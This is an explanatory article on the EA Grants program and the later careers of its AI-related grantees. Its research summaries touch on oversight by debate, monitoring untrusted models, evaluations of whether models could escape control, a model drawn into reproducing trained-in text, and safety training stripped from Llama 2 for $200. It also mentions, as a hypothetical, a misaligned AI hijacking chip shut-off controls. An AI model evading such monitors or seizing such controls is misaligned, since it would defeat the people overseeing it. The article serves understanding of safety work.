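# AI safety researchers and projects funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Grants, 2017–2020

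## What was EA Grants, and how much of its money went to AI work?

EA Grants was a program of small grants to individuals and early-stage projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened it in June 2017 and stopped considering new grants in April 2020. CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some recipients worked on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Others worked on AI governance (how governments, companies and other bodies should steer AI) or on forecasting how AI will develop. Several were still studying these subjects when they received their grants.

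Will MacAskill, then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), announced EA Grants at a conference in Boston in spring 2017. According to *CEA update, May 2017* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017), many people in the movement would take up direct work if they had secure funding, and CEA could not do everything itself. The program succeeded EA Ventures, a CEA scheme that had directed very little money to projects. *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* (Dalton, 2017) offered up to £100,000 per applicant and capped the year's total at £500,000. Max Dalton worked on CEA's research side at the time and later ran the organisation.

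The program had a particular gap in mind. Open Philanthropy, the large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was already the big funder in this area: it gave CEA itself $2.5 million, a grant listed under Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017). But a person who needed £8,000 for a few months of study was too small for a foundation of that size to notice, and small donors seldom had the time or expertise to judge dozens of such people. CEA thought the returns to filling these gaps were high. It also knew that this was an expensive way to give money away, and estimated that its staff distributed about £600 per hour of work, against roughly £20,000 per hour at Open Philanthropy. (The £600 figure works only if one counts the full £500,000 budget, some of which CEA had not yet allocated.)

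### How CEA chose the 2017 grantees

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, a review staff wrote that autumn, describes the selection in detail. CEA advertised the round late but still received 722 applications, more than it had planned for. Three staff members rejected 413 of them (57%) at first reading.

That left 309 applications. Staff scored each one on the applicant's track record, values and plans, weighted the scores by how well they thought each category predicted a project's success, and ranked the applicants by combined score. They then went down the ranking, discussed the applicants on whose scores they disagreed, and picked 63 to interview.

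Most candidates had three ten-minute interviews, and each interviewer concentrated on one of the categories. Candidates whom the staff already knew well had only one interview. If nobody at CEA could judge an applicant's skills, an outside technical expert held an extra interview. The staff then revised the scores, assigned money in rank order until it ran out, and adjusted the amounts for individual circumstances, including what each person would probably do without a grant. They selected 22 candidates, about 3% of applicants, and referred another 11 to Open Philanthropy.

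CEA gave more weight to applicants than to their proposals. Its staff put particular weight on "value alignment", meaning how far an applicant shared the aims of effective altruism. They ranked this above having a well-defined project because they expected grantees to change their plans. By the end of the year, CEA wanted to go further and judge mostly the applicant. The stated purpose of a grant is therefore a weaker guide than usual to what CEA hoped to achieve with its money.

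The emphasis on values also created a problem with conflicts of interest. The best evidence that somebody shared the movement's aims was that the person was already deep in the movement, and so the strongest applicants tended to be people the assessors knew. One member of the team was an applicant himself. CEA did not rule out grants to friends and colleagues. Its staff took these steps instead:

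- They anonymised the written applications for the first two rounds.
- They declared conflicts with finalists, found replacement interviewers, and stepped out of the decisions concerned.
- They tied scores to observable features of a person's abilities and plans, to leave less room for general impressions.
- They sent some proposals outside their expertise to Open Philanthropy.
- They kept the colleague who had applied out of every discussion of his application and hid his score and rank from him.

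These measures are sensible, but an anonymous form probably couldn't stay anonymous for long when it had to describe the applicant's track record to readers from the same small community. The anonymity ended at the interviews, where strangers had three conversations compared with one for known candidates.

CEA also unintentionally excluded a large group, people who wanted money for graduate degrees. *Projects I'd like to see*, a 2017 call for applications, invited people who needed graduate study to move into valuable work, but warned that CEA might be unable to fund everything on the list. CEA then determined that its charitable objects, the purposes on which a charity may legally spend, did not cover education expenses, which ruled out master's degrees and doctorates. The list of grantees therefore omits anyone who impressed CEA but wanted money for, say, a doctorate in machine learning.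 Open Philanthropy could pay for degrees and began to consider some of these applicants. CEA did not name the 11 people it referred to Open Philanthropy, and some of them may have been working on AI.

### The 2017 grants bearing on AI

CEA published its 2017 grants in a spreadsheet linked from the review. The original does not turn up in searches, so the amounts below come from a copy that a community member made for an analysis of where EA funding went. The copy is slightly incomplete. Its 20 legible rows add up to £366,244, but CEA reported allocating £369,924. CEA's own counts also differ, with 22 selected candidates in the autumn review and 21 funded projects in the year-end overview (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017).

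The missing £3,680 was probably not an AI grant. A commenter under the autumn review gave the split by cause as 65% for the EA community, 33% for the long-term future, and 1% each for animal welfare and for global health and development. The legible rows match the two large shares and include one animal welfare grant, but they contain no global health grant, and £3,680 is almost exactly 1% of the total. Most likely, a single global health row was lost. Adding it would also bring the count to 21. It is unclear what happened to the 22nd candidate.

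Five of the grants paid for research or study on AI itself:

| Grantee | Amount | What the grant was for |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | £28,630 | A monograph on the ethics and risks of AI, written with Hilary Greaves of the University of Oxford |
| Katja Grace | £18,385 | Empirical research on AI forecasting at AI Impacts, through an additional part-time employee |
| Jade Leung | £8,000 | Study to fill gaps in global governance, theories of international cooperation, and AI safety |
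| Girish Sastry | £6,180 | Self-study in machine learning, built around projects, as preparation for technical AI safety work |
| Zac Kenton | £5,710 | Initial machine learning research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, and its publication |
| **Total** | **£66,905** | |

Another four have an indirect link:

| Grantee | Amount | What the grant was for |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | £58,825 | A new version of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where people also discuss AI alignment |
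| Matthew Gentzel | £17,650 | Modelling risks and writing on policy and strategy at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, plus self-study |
| Ben Pace | £5,150 | Community infrastructure, mainly help with the new LessWrong |
| Brian Tse | £662 | Research on how to present effective altruism in China, and on careers there |

The share that went to AI therefore depends on which grants are counted. The five direct grants make up 18% of the £369,924. Adding the two LessWrong grants brings the total to £130,880, or 35%. All nine grants total £149,192, or 40%.

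LessWrong accounts for nearly all of the difference. The five direct grants together came to only about £3,000 more than the money for LessWrong. CEA listed both LessWrong grants under "Effective Altruism Community", not as AI work, and described them in terms of moderation, code, design and getting good writers to post. Someone who thinks alignment research depended heavily on having a good place to discuss it could reasonably count the whole sum as AI work, but an estimate of what CEA spent on AI researchers should exclude it.

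The case for counting Gentzel and Tse is weaker. Neither description mentions AI, and the main reason to include them is that both later worked on AI policy or governance. Including them for that reason would bias any assessment of whether the grants worked, because grantees would be counted on the basis of their success. Applying the rule consistently would also require looking up the later careers of the other eleven people on the list. 18% seems the best figure for the share of the money CEA spent on AI work, with 35% as a defensible broad one.

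Even 18% is a little high if one counts only technical alignment research. Kenton's grant was for machine learning research, and its description doesn't mention safety. Leung's and Sastry's grants paid for time to learn. Sastry's, at £6,180, comes closest to technical alignment work, since the plan included working directly with an AI safety researcher. EA Grants' AI funding in 2017 mostly helped people prepare to work on AI, and it also supported one book and one forecasting project.

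For comparison, the largest grants after LessWrong's were £45,242 for the philosopher Theron Pummer to write on ethics and effective altruism, and £44,120 for Duncan Sabien to develop a rationality program for 12- to 14-year-olds. AI grants made up a larger share of the long-term future category, at a little over half of the £120,515 in the legible rows. The rest of that category went to Gentzel's grant and to research on feeding people after a global catastrophe and on biological risk.

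The total used to calculate AI's share is also uncertain because CEA held back the other £130,076 of its budget to give more to some of the same grantees if they performed well. A year later it wrote that the round had distributed "around £500,000", which might mean it paid out the extra money or might just be the budget rounded. CEA has not published any top-up payments, so the tables show initial allocations, and some grantees may have received more.

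### What CEA thought would have happened without the money

In the 2017 review, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that about one quarter of the funded projects would not have happened without EA Grants. Grantees would have spent less time on the others, because they would have looked for money elsewhere, taken paid work on the side, or gone into debt. In reply to a comment, a member of the grants team estimated that the grants led to ten additional years of work by grantees and took about 0.42 years of staff time, calling this a "really rough guess".

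This is the only counterfactual estimate for the whole program that CEA has made public, and it is weak evidence. The people who had just chosen the grantees made the estimate before most of the work was done. CEA did not describe a method or break the figure down by grant. A quarter of 22 is five or six projects, which could include all five of the direct AI grants or none.

The estimate is still somewhat informative because CEA had a strong incentive to present its grants as decisive, yet its staff thought that around three quarters of the projects would have gone ahead in some form without the money. If that is roughly right, the default assumption about any one grantee should be that the grant sped up the work or paid for extra hours, unless there is specific evidence that it did more.

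### The later rounds, and how the program ended

At the end of 2017 CEA planned to keep EA Grants open throughout 2018, with a budget of about £2 million, but it did not have the staff. As a stopgap it ran a referral round, open only to people who received the application link through CEA's contacts. According to CEA's *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018), this led to 22 grants worth about $850,000. The average grant was around $39,000, well above the 2017 average even after converting currencies. CEA acknowledged that the referral system made it less likely to hear of projects from outside its own networks. Some people who might have developed good proposals also didn't do so because they didn't know money was available.

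In the same announcement, CEA reopened the program to the public in September 2018 and allowed at most 100 applicants past a short initial form. The program granted less than $200,000 in 2019 and early 2020 combined.

CEA never published a list of grantees for the later rounds. EA Grants gave out about $1.5 million in total, including about $480,000 in the 2017 round, so the 18% (or 35%, or 40%) AI share describes slightly less than a third of the money. The AI share of the rest is unknown. It was not zero, since CEA mentioned one grant from this period to help an unnamed researcher move from traditional political science into AI politics and strategy, but a handful of examples can't support an estimate. Applying the 2017 percentages to the later rounds would be a mistake, because CEA had changed how it found applicants and the typical size of a grant.

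EA Grants was poorly administered. Nobody worked on it full time until December 2018, when CEA hired Nicole Ross to run it. She spent most of the following year reconstructing what had happened. Ross (2019) reported that CEA had not kept well-organised records of applications or decisions, and that staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without documenting them. At least one grantee waited about a year between promise and payment. Ross knew of delays that had contributed to financial or career difficulties. By 2019 CEA could usually pay within a month of receiving bank details.

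Ross made 11 grants worth about $150,000 in that first year, and came to doubt that the program was still needed. Many applicants were also applying to EA Funds, a separate set of grantmaking funds that was then part of CEA and included the Long-Term Future Fund. In April 2020 CEA stopped considering new grants and sent applicants to EA Funds.

### The evaluation that CEA did not publish

CEA checked, at least in part, whether grantees did what it had paid them to do, but it published little of what it found. When first reviewing the program, Ross found a "mixed track record": some grants seemed quite exciting and some promising, while others raised concerns or lacked the information needed to judge them. Ross did not name the grants or say how many fell into each group. Ross promised a write-up of the grants evaluated since December 2018, but CEA never published it.

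Only one sentence is about the AI grants in particular. In December 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism listed as one of its "early wins" that some of the people it had funded for machine learning research were producing publications and had gained opportunities from the funded work. The sentence appeared a few months after the awards, in a document promoting CEA's year, and did not identify the people or the papers.

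In September 2022 an anonymous critic wrote, in a long examination of CEA's community-building projects, that CEA had distributed roughly $1.5 million through EA Grants and had said repeatedly that it would assess the results, but had released neither an assessment nor, for most of the money, the grantees' names. This was especially disappointing because the program's aims included "information value" for the rest of the community. The critic's quick look at the 2017 list was consistent with Ross's verdict. For instance, the LessWrong grant had clearly achieved its goal, but it was not obvious that the rationality program for young teenagers had.

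The critic thought even simple counts, short of a full study, would help: how many grants fell into each of Ross's groups, how they divided by cause, and whether the referral grants looked better or worse than the others. There were only about 55 grants to review, and Ross had already done some of the work.

Dalton, by then CEA's executive director, replied that publishing the internal evaluations was not worth the staff time. Dalton thought the program's problems had been so serious that other grantmakers would learn little from it, and that several of them had since run better experiments of the same kind. CEA's board and main funders knew how the program had gone and had been able to ask questions. A basic write-up would take less effort, but Dalton expected it to be even less useful because EA Grants had paid out nothing for about three years.

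Dalton has a point if an evaluation is meant to teach people how to run a grants program, because the main lessons were about record-keeping and staffing, and Ross had already made them public. But the critic was also asking how the grants themselves had turned out, and a badly administered grant can still go to the right person. That question arguably gets easier to answer with time, since it takes years to see what becomes of someone who was paid to study machine learning for a few months.

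CEA has since conceded part of the criticism. On its *Mistakes we've made* page, last updated in January 2024, it admits that it carried out no public assessment of grant performance despite committing to one several times, and that ongoing assessment would very likely have made the program more effective. CEA has not published its internal evaluations or a list of the grantees after 2017, though the list would have taken far less staff time to produce.

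## What did the grantees funded for AI ethics and machine learning research go on to do?

Amanda Askell received the largest of the five direct AI grants and Zac Kenton the smallest. Both now do alignment research, Askell at Anthropic and Kenton at Google DeepMind. Kenton probably delivered the work CEA funded within a few months, but Askell apparently did not and became well known for other work.

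### Askell's unwritten book

Askell hoped that lecturers would build graduate courses in AI ethics for computer scientists around her monograph with Hilary Greaves, and that the book would give the subject a solid theoretical basis.

The book does not seem to exist. *Hilary Greaves' home page* lists papers going back to 2004 but nothing written with Askell. The list dates from May 2023, and searches turn up no later book.

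There are some possible reasons. Greaves became founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2017 and ran it until 2022. Askell finished a doctorate on ethics in infinite worlds at New York University in 2018 and, according to the Wikipedia article *Amanda Askell*, joined OpenAI that November. The Centre for Effective Altruism says none of the 2017 grants ran for longer than a year, so the money would have run out at about the time Askell took the job. The job may have displaced the book, but that is only a guess.

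Askell worked on policy and ethics at OpenAI. A speaker page for an April 2019 talk at Harvard lists the topics of this work as responsible AI development, cooperation and "safety via debate". In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human who could not have worked out the answer alone decides between them. Askell's list of works includes *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article written with Geoffrey Irving. The Harvard talk was about whether competition could lead companies to cut corners on safety. Two years later Askell left OpenAI to join the group that founded Anthropic, reportedly because OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority.

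### A general language assistant

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described Anthropic's first alignment experiments, which used a simple method. They called an AI "aligned" if it was helpful, honest and harmless, but admitted that these criteria were ambiguous and could conflict, for example when a user wants help with something dangerous. Askell was one of six core research contributors and is named first because the main contributors are listed alphabetically.

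They began with a prompt, which is text placed before whatever the user types. A language model continues text in the style of what came before, so two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

A long prompt takes up space in the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, so the researchers looked for a way to train the prompt's effect into the model. Ordinary finetuning (further training on a small set of texts) has a different effect from prompting. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model finetuned on that list learns that such lists are common but does not start a new conversation by predicting 64.

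Their solution, "context distillation", has three steps:

1. Give the original model the prompt *C*, and record the probabilities it assigns to a large body of ordinary text *X*.
2. Give a copy of the model the same text without the prompt.
3. Adjust the copy until its probabilities match the recorded ones.

Training adjusts the copy's parameters θ to minimise the loss L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, C is the prompt, and D_KL measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. The copy then behaves roughly as the original does when given the prompt.

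Askell and colleagues tried this on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse response, and checked which one the model favoured. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models did better with it. Harmlessness scores also rose, even though the prompt contained no refusals. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models worse but the two largest models better. It slightly reduced accuracy on a separate language test. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests, although human raters preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time.

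These are modest results on a test that the researchers wrote themselves. The models scored best on honesty, but the honesty questions partly measured how much a model knew, and the researchers noted that the models "certainly do fabricate information" in conversation.

The rest of the work was about how to train a model on human judgments. In imitation learning, a model copies good examples. In preference modelling, it learns to score better responses above worse ones, and developers can use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Preference modelling did much better than imitation learning when the examples formed a ranking, such as summaries from worst to best, but helped little when there were only two possible labels, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Preference models also needed fewer expensive human comparisons if they first trained on public data such as votes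 on Stack Exchange and Reddit.

### Claude's character and constitution

By October 2026 Askell was leading the team that shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Valentine (2026) also calls Askell the primary author of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from February 2026, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) said the constitution was 20,000 words long and discussed how Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning, where a model learns from examples, and reinforcement learning.

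The document became public by accident in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. The text was not in the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation, so the model had apparently learned it in training. Askell soon confirmed this, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. Anthropic released a full constitution on January 22, 2026, and gave up the copyright so that anyone could reuse it.

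The constitution relies heavily on explanation, whereas the 2021 prompt had only shown the desired behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the constitution as a thorough account of the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Askell told Valentine that the aim was for Claude to "use good judgment in difficult cases", and that for now models should be very responsive to human oversight. The two projects do have something in common, since Askell and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that repeated context distillation might give a model something like a "pseudo-identity".

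Joe Carlsmith contributed to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, as did many other people and several Claude models. He discussed the work at Yale Law School in March 2026 (Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). According to the document, it is the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and Claude is its main intended reader. It covers the general-access models but not some specialised ones, and Anthropic concedes that Claude does not always behave as it describes.

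I don't think CEA can claim the constitution as the AI ethics book that Askell never finished, because the constitution came more than eight years later, with different co-authors and a different purpose. At most, CEA picked someone who went on to do important work on the grant's subject, which was its aim in giving more weight to applicants than to their plans.

### Kenton's first machine learning research

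Kenton had just finished a doctorate in theoretical physics, on string theory and cosmology, when CEA funded his research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA). *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton et al., 2017), published in November 2017, is very probably the funded work. Kenton was joint first author and gave MILA as his only affiliation, and the date fits. The acknowledgements thank several funders but not CEA, so the link is an inference. If it is right, Kenton was probably also one of the unnamed machine learning grantees whose publications CEA counted as an "early win" that December.

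The research is about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network. The goal of training is to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. At each step, SGD takes a random batch of *S* examples, estimates which change in the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and adjusts the parameters in that direction by an amount set by the learning rate η. The estimate is noisy because it uses only some of the data, and larger batches make it less noisy.

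Jastrzębski and colleagues approximated this process by a continuous equation:

dθ = −g(θ) dt + √(η/S) R(θ) dW

θ stands for the parameters, g for the true gradient (the slope of the loss) and dW for random noise. R determines the noise's shape and comes from the gradient covariance, which describes how the slope varies across training examples. The learning rate η and batch size S appear only as the ratio η/S, so doubling both should leave training almost unchanged over the same number of passes through the data.

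The ratio also affects which minimum, or low point of the loss, training ends in. In a wide minimum, the loss stays low even if the parameters shift a little, and networks that end in wide minima often do better on new data. Suppose the loss near a minimum is shaped like a bowl with zero loss at the bottom, and the gradient covariance equals the Hessian *H*, the matrix that describes the bowl's curvature. The expected loss is then (η/4S) × Tr(H), where Tr(H) is the total curvature. For the same expected loss, a higher ratio means less curvature and so a wider minimum.

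The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. A network trained on small photographs followed nearly the same course with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 as with 0.005 and 640. On a set of clothing images, higher ratios of learning rate to batch size came with wider minima and better accuracy on unseen examples. In another test, varying either the learning rate or the batch size in cycles gave about 90.2% accuracy, against 88.2% when both stayed constant. Runs with the same ratio stopped matching when the researchers multiplied the learning rate and batch size by too large a factor, and this happened at smaller factors on small datasets.

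The three-factor relationship relies heavily on the assumption that the covariance equals the Hessian. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) treated the Hessian as a fourth factor. Their numerical results supported a four-factor relationship and suggested that the three-factor one may not hold when the covariance and the Hessian differ. This affects the practical observation about η/S less than it affects the exact formula.

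None of this work was safety research. The grant seems to have helped a physicist get started in machine learning, on a problem where the mathematics of physics was useful.

### Kenton at Oxford and DeepMind

Kenton moved into safety research soon afterwards, first as a research assistant to Owain Evans at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then from 2018 to 2019 as a postdoctoral researcher in OATML, the university's applied machine learning group. OATML's page *Zac Kenton* describes a 2019 experiment in which he, Evans and others trained agents to avoid catastrophes in simple grid-shaped worlds. Even agents that performed almost perfectly in 1,000 training worlds did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new ones. Simple changes to the training made catastrophes much rarer but did not eliminate them.

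Kenton then joined DeepMind's AGI safety team and worked on a related problem, goal misgeneralization. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, even though its developers rewarded the right one. For example, suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching the customer's house, and in training the customer always has a red door. The robot may learn to look for red doors. On a street where the customer's door is blue, it would then navigate competently to a neighbour's house with a red door. The developers would see nothing wrong in training, because both goals earn the same reward there.

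Kenton's best-known work since then is probably *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, which ML Anthology lists as a 2024 conference paper with him as first author. It tested the debate idea that Askell had worked on at OpenAI. Stronger language models argued, and a weaker one judged, standing in for a human who supervises a more capable AI. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model tries to persuade the judge, and with letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. Compared with the judge alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, but results on other tasks were mixed. The models are now old, and a weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person.

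More recent work at DeepMind has addressed some of debate's weaknesses. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the problem of obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater splits an easy question into so many hard ones that the opponent cannot find the flaw. In their team's "prover-estimator" version of debate, the opponent puts a probability on each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so. In a separate study of fact-checking, AI-generated evidence helped human raters a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much. Most of the team's recent experiments on debate are still unpublished, so it is hard to say how well debate works with current models.

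Kenton is still a research scientist in AI safety at DeepMind. He was one of 23 core contributors to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's main safety plan. The plan has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using methods such as debate to improve human oversight. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would with an untrusted employee.

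### Does safety work inside AI companies reduce risk?

Askell and Kenton both work for companies competing to build more capable AI, and people concerned about AI risk disagree about whether alignment researchers should work at such companies.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, discussed such work in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and thinks that working out what to do is easier than getting it done amid a frontier company's competing constraints. If that is right, the work needs someone inside the company. Shah and Farquhar report that their team helped add probes to Google's products, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The change affected many parts of the company's systems, and an outsider could hardly have made it.

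The opposing argument is that alignment makes AI more useful, which brings in customers and money for the next, more dangerous model. Anthropic's 2021 experiments give this some support, since the prompt that made large models more harmless also made them better at programming. This was good for safety because it gave companies less reason to skip alignment, but it also means that alignment research can speed up the development of the AI it is supposed to make safe.

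Safety and product work have also become less separate at DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, but now works closely with the Gemini teams on alignment. They think this work will carry over to the models that will speed up AI research, because current models are similar enough to them. A critic could accept this and still object that the work makes Gemini a better product.

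The objection depends largely on how fast the companies would have moved without these researchers, which nobody can observe. It seems stronger against Askell's work than Kenton's, because Claude's character is part of what Anthropic sells, whereas research on debate is mainly useful for supervising systems that people can't easily check, and other companies can use what DeepMind publishes. But millions of people talk to models like Claude, and a company that neglected its models' character would still release them. Askell told Valentine that not trying to teach models to be good "seems kind of crazy". That is a good reason for someone to do the job, but it doesn't settle whether the company as a whole makes AI safer.

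## What did the grantees who worked on AI governance go on to do?

Jade Leung, Girish Sastry, Matthew Gentzel and Brian Tse received a total of £32,492 in the 2017 round. All four later worked on AI governance, although only Leung's grant was for studying it. Leung, Sastry, Gentzel and Askell all spent time at OpenAI.

### Leung's route into government

Besides governance, Leung wanted to gain "interactive expertise" in AI safety, meaning enough knowledge to hold a useful conversation with specialists without being one.

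Two years later, in her Oxford doctoral thesis in international relations, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) set out a model of how governments, firms and researchers compete over what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, such as AI. These technologies promise great economic value and also affect national security. In her model, the three groups mostly help one another at first. Governments need the firms' technology, and both fund research. As the technology matures, governments try to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge and products to rival countries.

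Leung checked the model against the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, then applied it to AI. She predicted that AI firms would face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national defence. She also predicted that researchers would lose political influence, although employee protests at AI firms suggested the opposite at the time. Finally, she expected governments to control the spread of AI with tools such as export controls. That prediction held up, since the US barred sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022. However, three cases from one country are a small sample, and she chose technologies that the government already considered strategic.

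While working on the thesis, Leung helped found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's *Jade Leung* lists her as its former Head of Research and Partnerships. She then advised OpenAI on governance and policy, and was promoted to governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud.

In October 2023 Leung took a large pay cut to become chief technology officer of the UK's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. According to TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024), her main task was to design and oversee tests of whether AI models could help someone carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The institute was also developing more speculative tests of whether a model could escape its developers' control. By September 2024 it had tested two models before their release, including Anthropic's Claude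 3.5 Sonnet. Leung told TIME that a body representing the public should decide how to govern AI, rather than the companies that build it. The institute still needed those companies' cooperation, because the government had to negotiate early access to their models.

Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and kept her post at the institute. The government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* described the adviser role's purpose as helping the UK gain from AI and prepare for its effects. She stepped back from both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

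Of the four, Leung followed her original plan most closely. Designing tests for dangerous capabilities requires the mixture of governance and technical knowledge that she asked CEA to pay for. It is much less clear that she needed CEA's money to get it. She already had the backing of the Rhodes Trust, which she thanks in her thesis for its "generous and unwavering support", and colleagues at Oxford who specialised in the subject. The thesis acknowledgements do not mention CEA.

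### Sastry and the case for governing chips

Sastry had planned to move from self-study into technical safety research, but instead joined OpenAI's policy research team and worked on forecasting, security policy and compute governance, which means controlling AI through computing power ("compute").

The main result is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long report with 19 authors. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are public, but a chip is a physical object that only one user can fully use at a time. Compute also matters a great deal to the most advanced models. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while computing power per dollar doubled only about every two years. Developers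 made up the difference by spending more on chips.

The case for compute as a point of control rests on four properties:

- **Detectability.** Advanced AI needs large, power-hungry data centres. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each set of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.
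- **Quantifiability.** Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. They have no comparable measure of a researcher's talent.
- **Supply chain concentration.** One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

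Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

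The last column is part of the reason for regulating development. In most industries, regulators can wait until a product reaches the market. Few organisations can make a frontier model, but many people can run a copy of one. If someone steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), regulators are unlikely to find every copy. A model could also do damage while its developer is still using it internally.

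### What governments could do with chips

Sastry and colleagues describe twelve possible policies but do not endorse them all, and they disagreed among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. They sort the policies into those that help governments see what developers are doing, those that change who gets compute, and those that enforce rules.

The mildest policies would make AI development more visible. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and report big training runs. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips. To change who gets compute, governments could subsidise it for universities or beneficial research, or pool it in a joint international project.

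The enforcement policies are more drastic. Chipmakers could limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, making it hard to assemble a cluster large enough for frontier training. A chip could also carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence expires. Or chips could block a very large training run until several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. That would stop a single reckless developer, but it would also give each signatory a veto over technical progress.

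Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, already required American companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so the rule would affect only large companies.

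Their assumptions imply a price much higher than $100 million. An H100 chip can do 990 trillion operations per second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ per hour at the 30% utilisation they assume. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take around 94 million chip-hours, which cost about $520 million at their price of $5.60 per hour. The $100 million figure fits GPT-4, which used around a fifth as much compute. The correction strengthens their point that the threshold spared small developers.

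### The limits of the argument

Sastry and colleagues spend much of the report on what could go wrong. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability each year, and developers may learn to spread training across many small data centres that are harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues respond that the best models keep getting more expensive even as last year's get cheaper. As long as more compute makes models more capable, a few companies will reach each new level first, and governments can watch them.

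Compute governance works only for dangers that appear first in the largest models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations, and a harmful biological model might not need many more. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip.

Using compute to govern AI also has drawbacks. Reports on customers' computing could expose private information and trade secrets. Hackers or a misaligned AI might take over a mechanism for switching chips off remotely. A government that controls access to compute could favour established companies or suppress dissent. Export controls encourage smuggling and give China more reason to build a supply chain that the US can't influence.

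Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, using privacy-preserving technology, reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and writing legal safeguards into any controls. They would reserve controls on compute for harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. The first recommendation places little burden on regulators, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, but it also leaves a growing amount of capable hardware outside the rules. The researchers accept this and conclude that society should use the compute it can govern to build defences against what people will eventually do with the rest.

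### How the argument has fared since 2024

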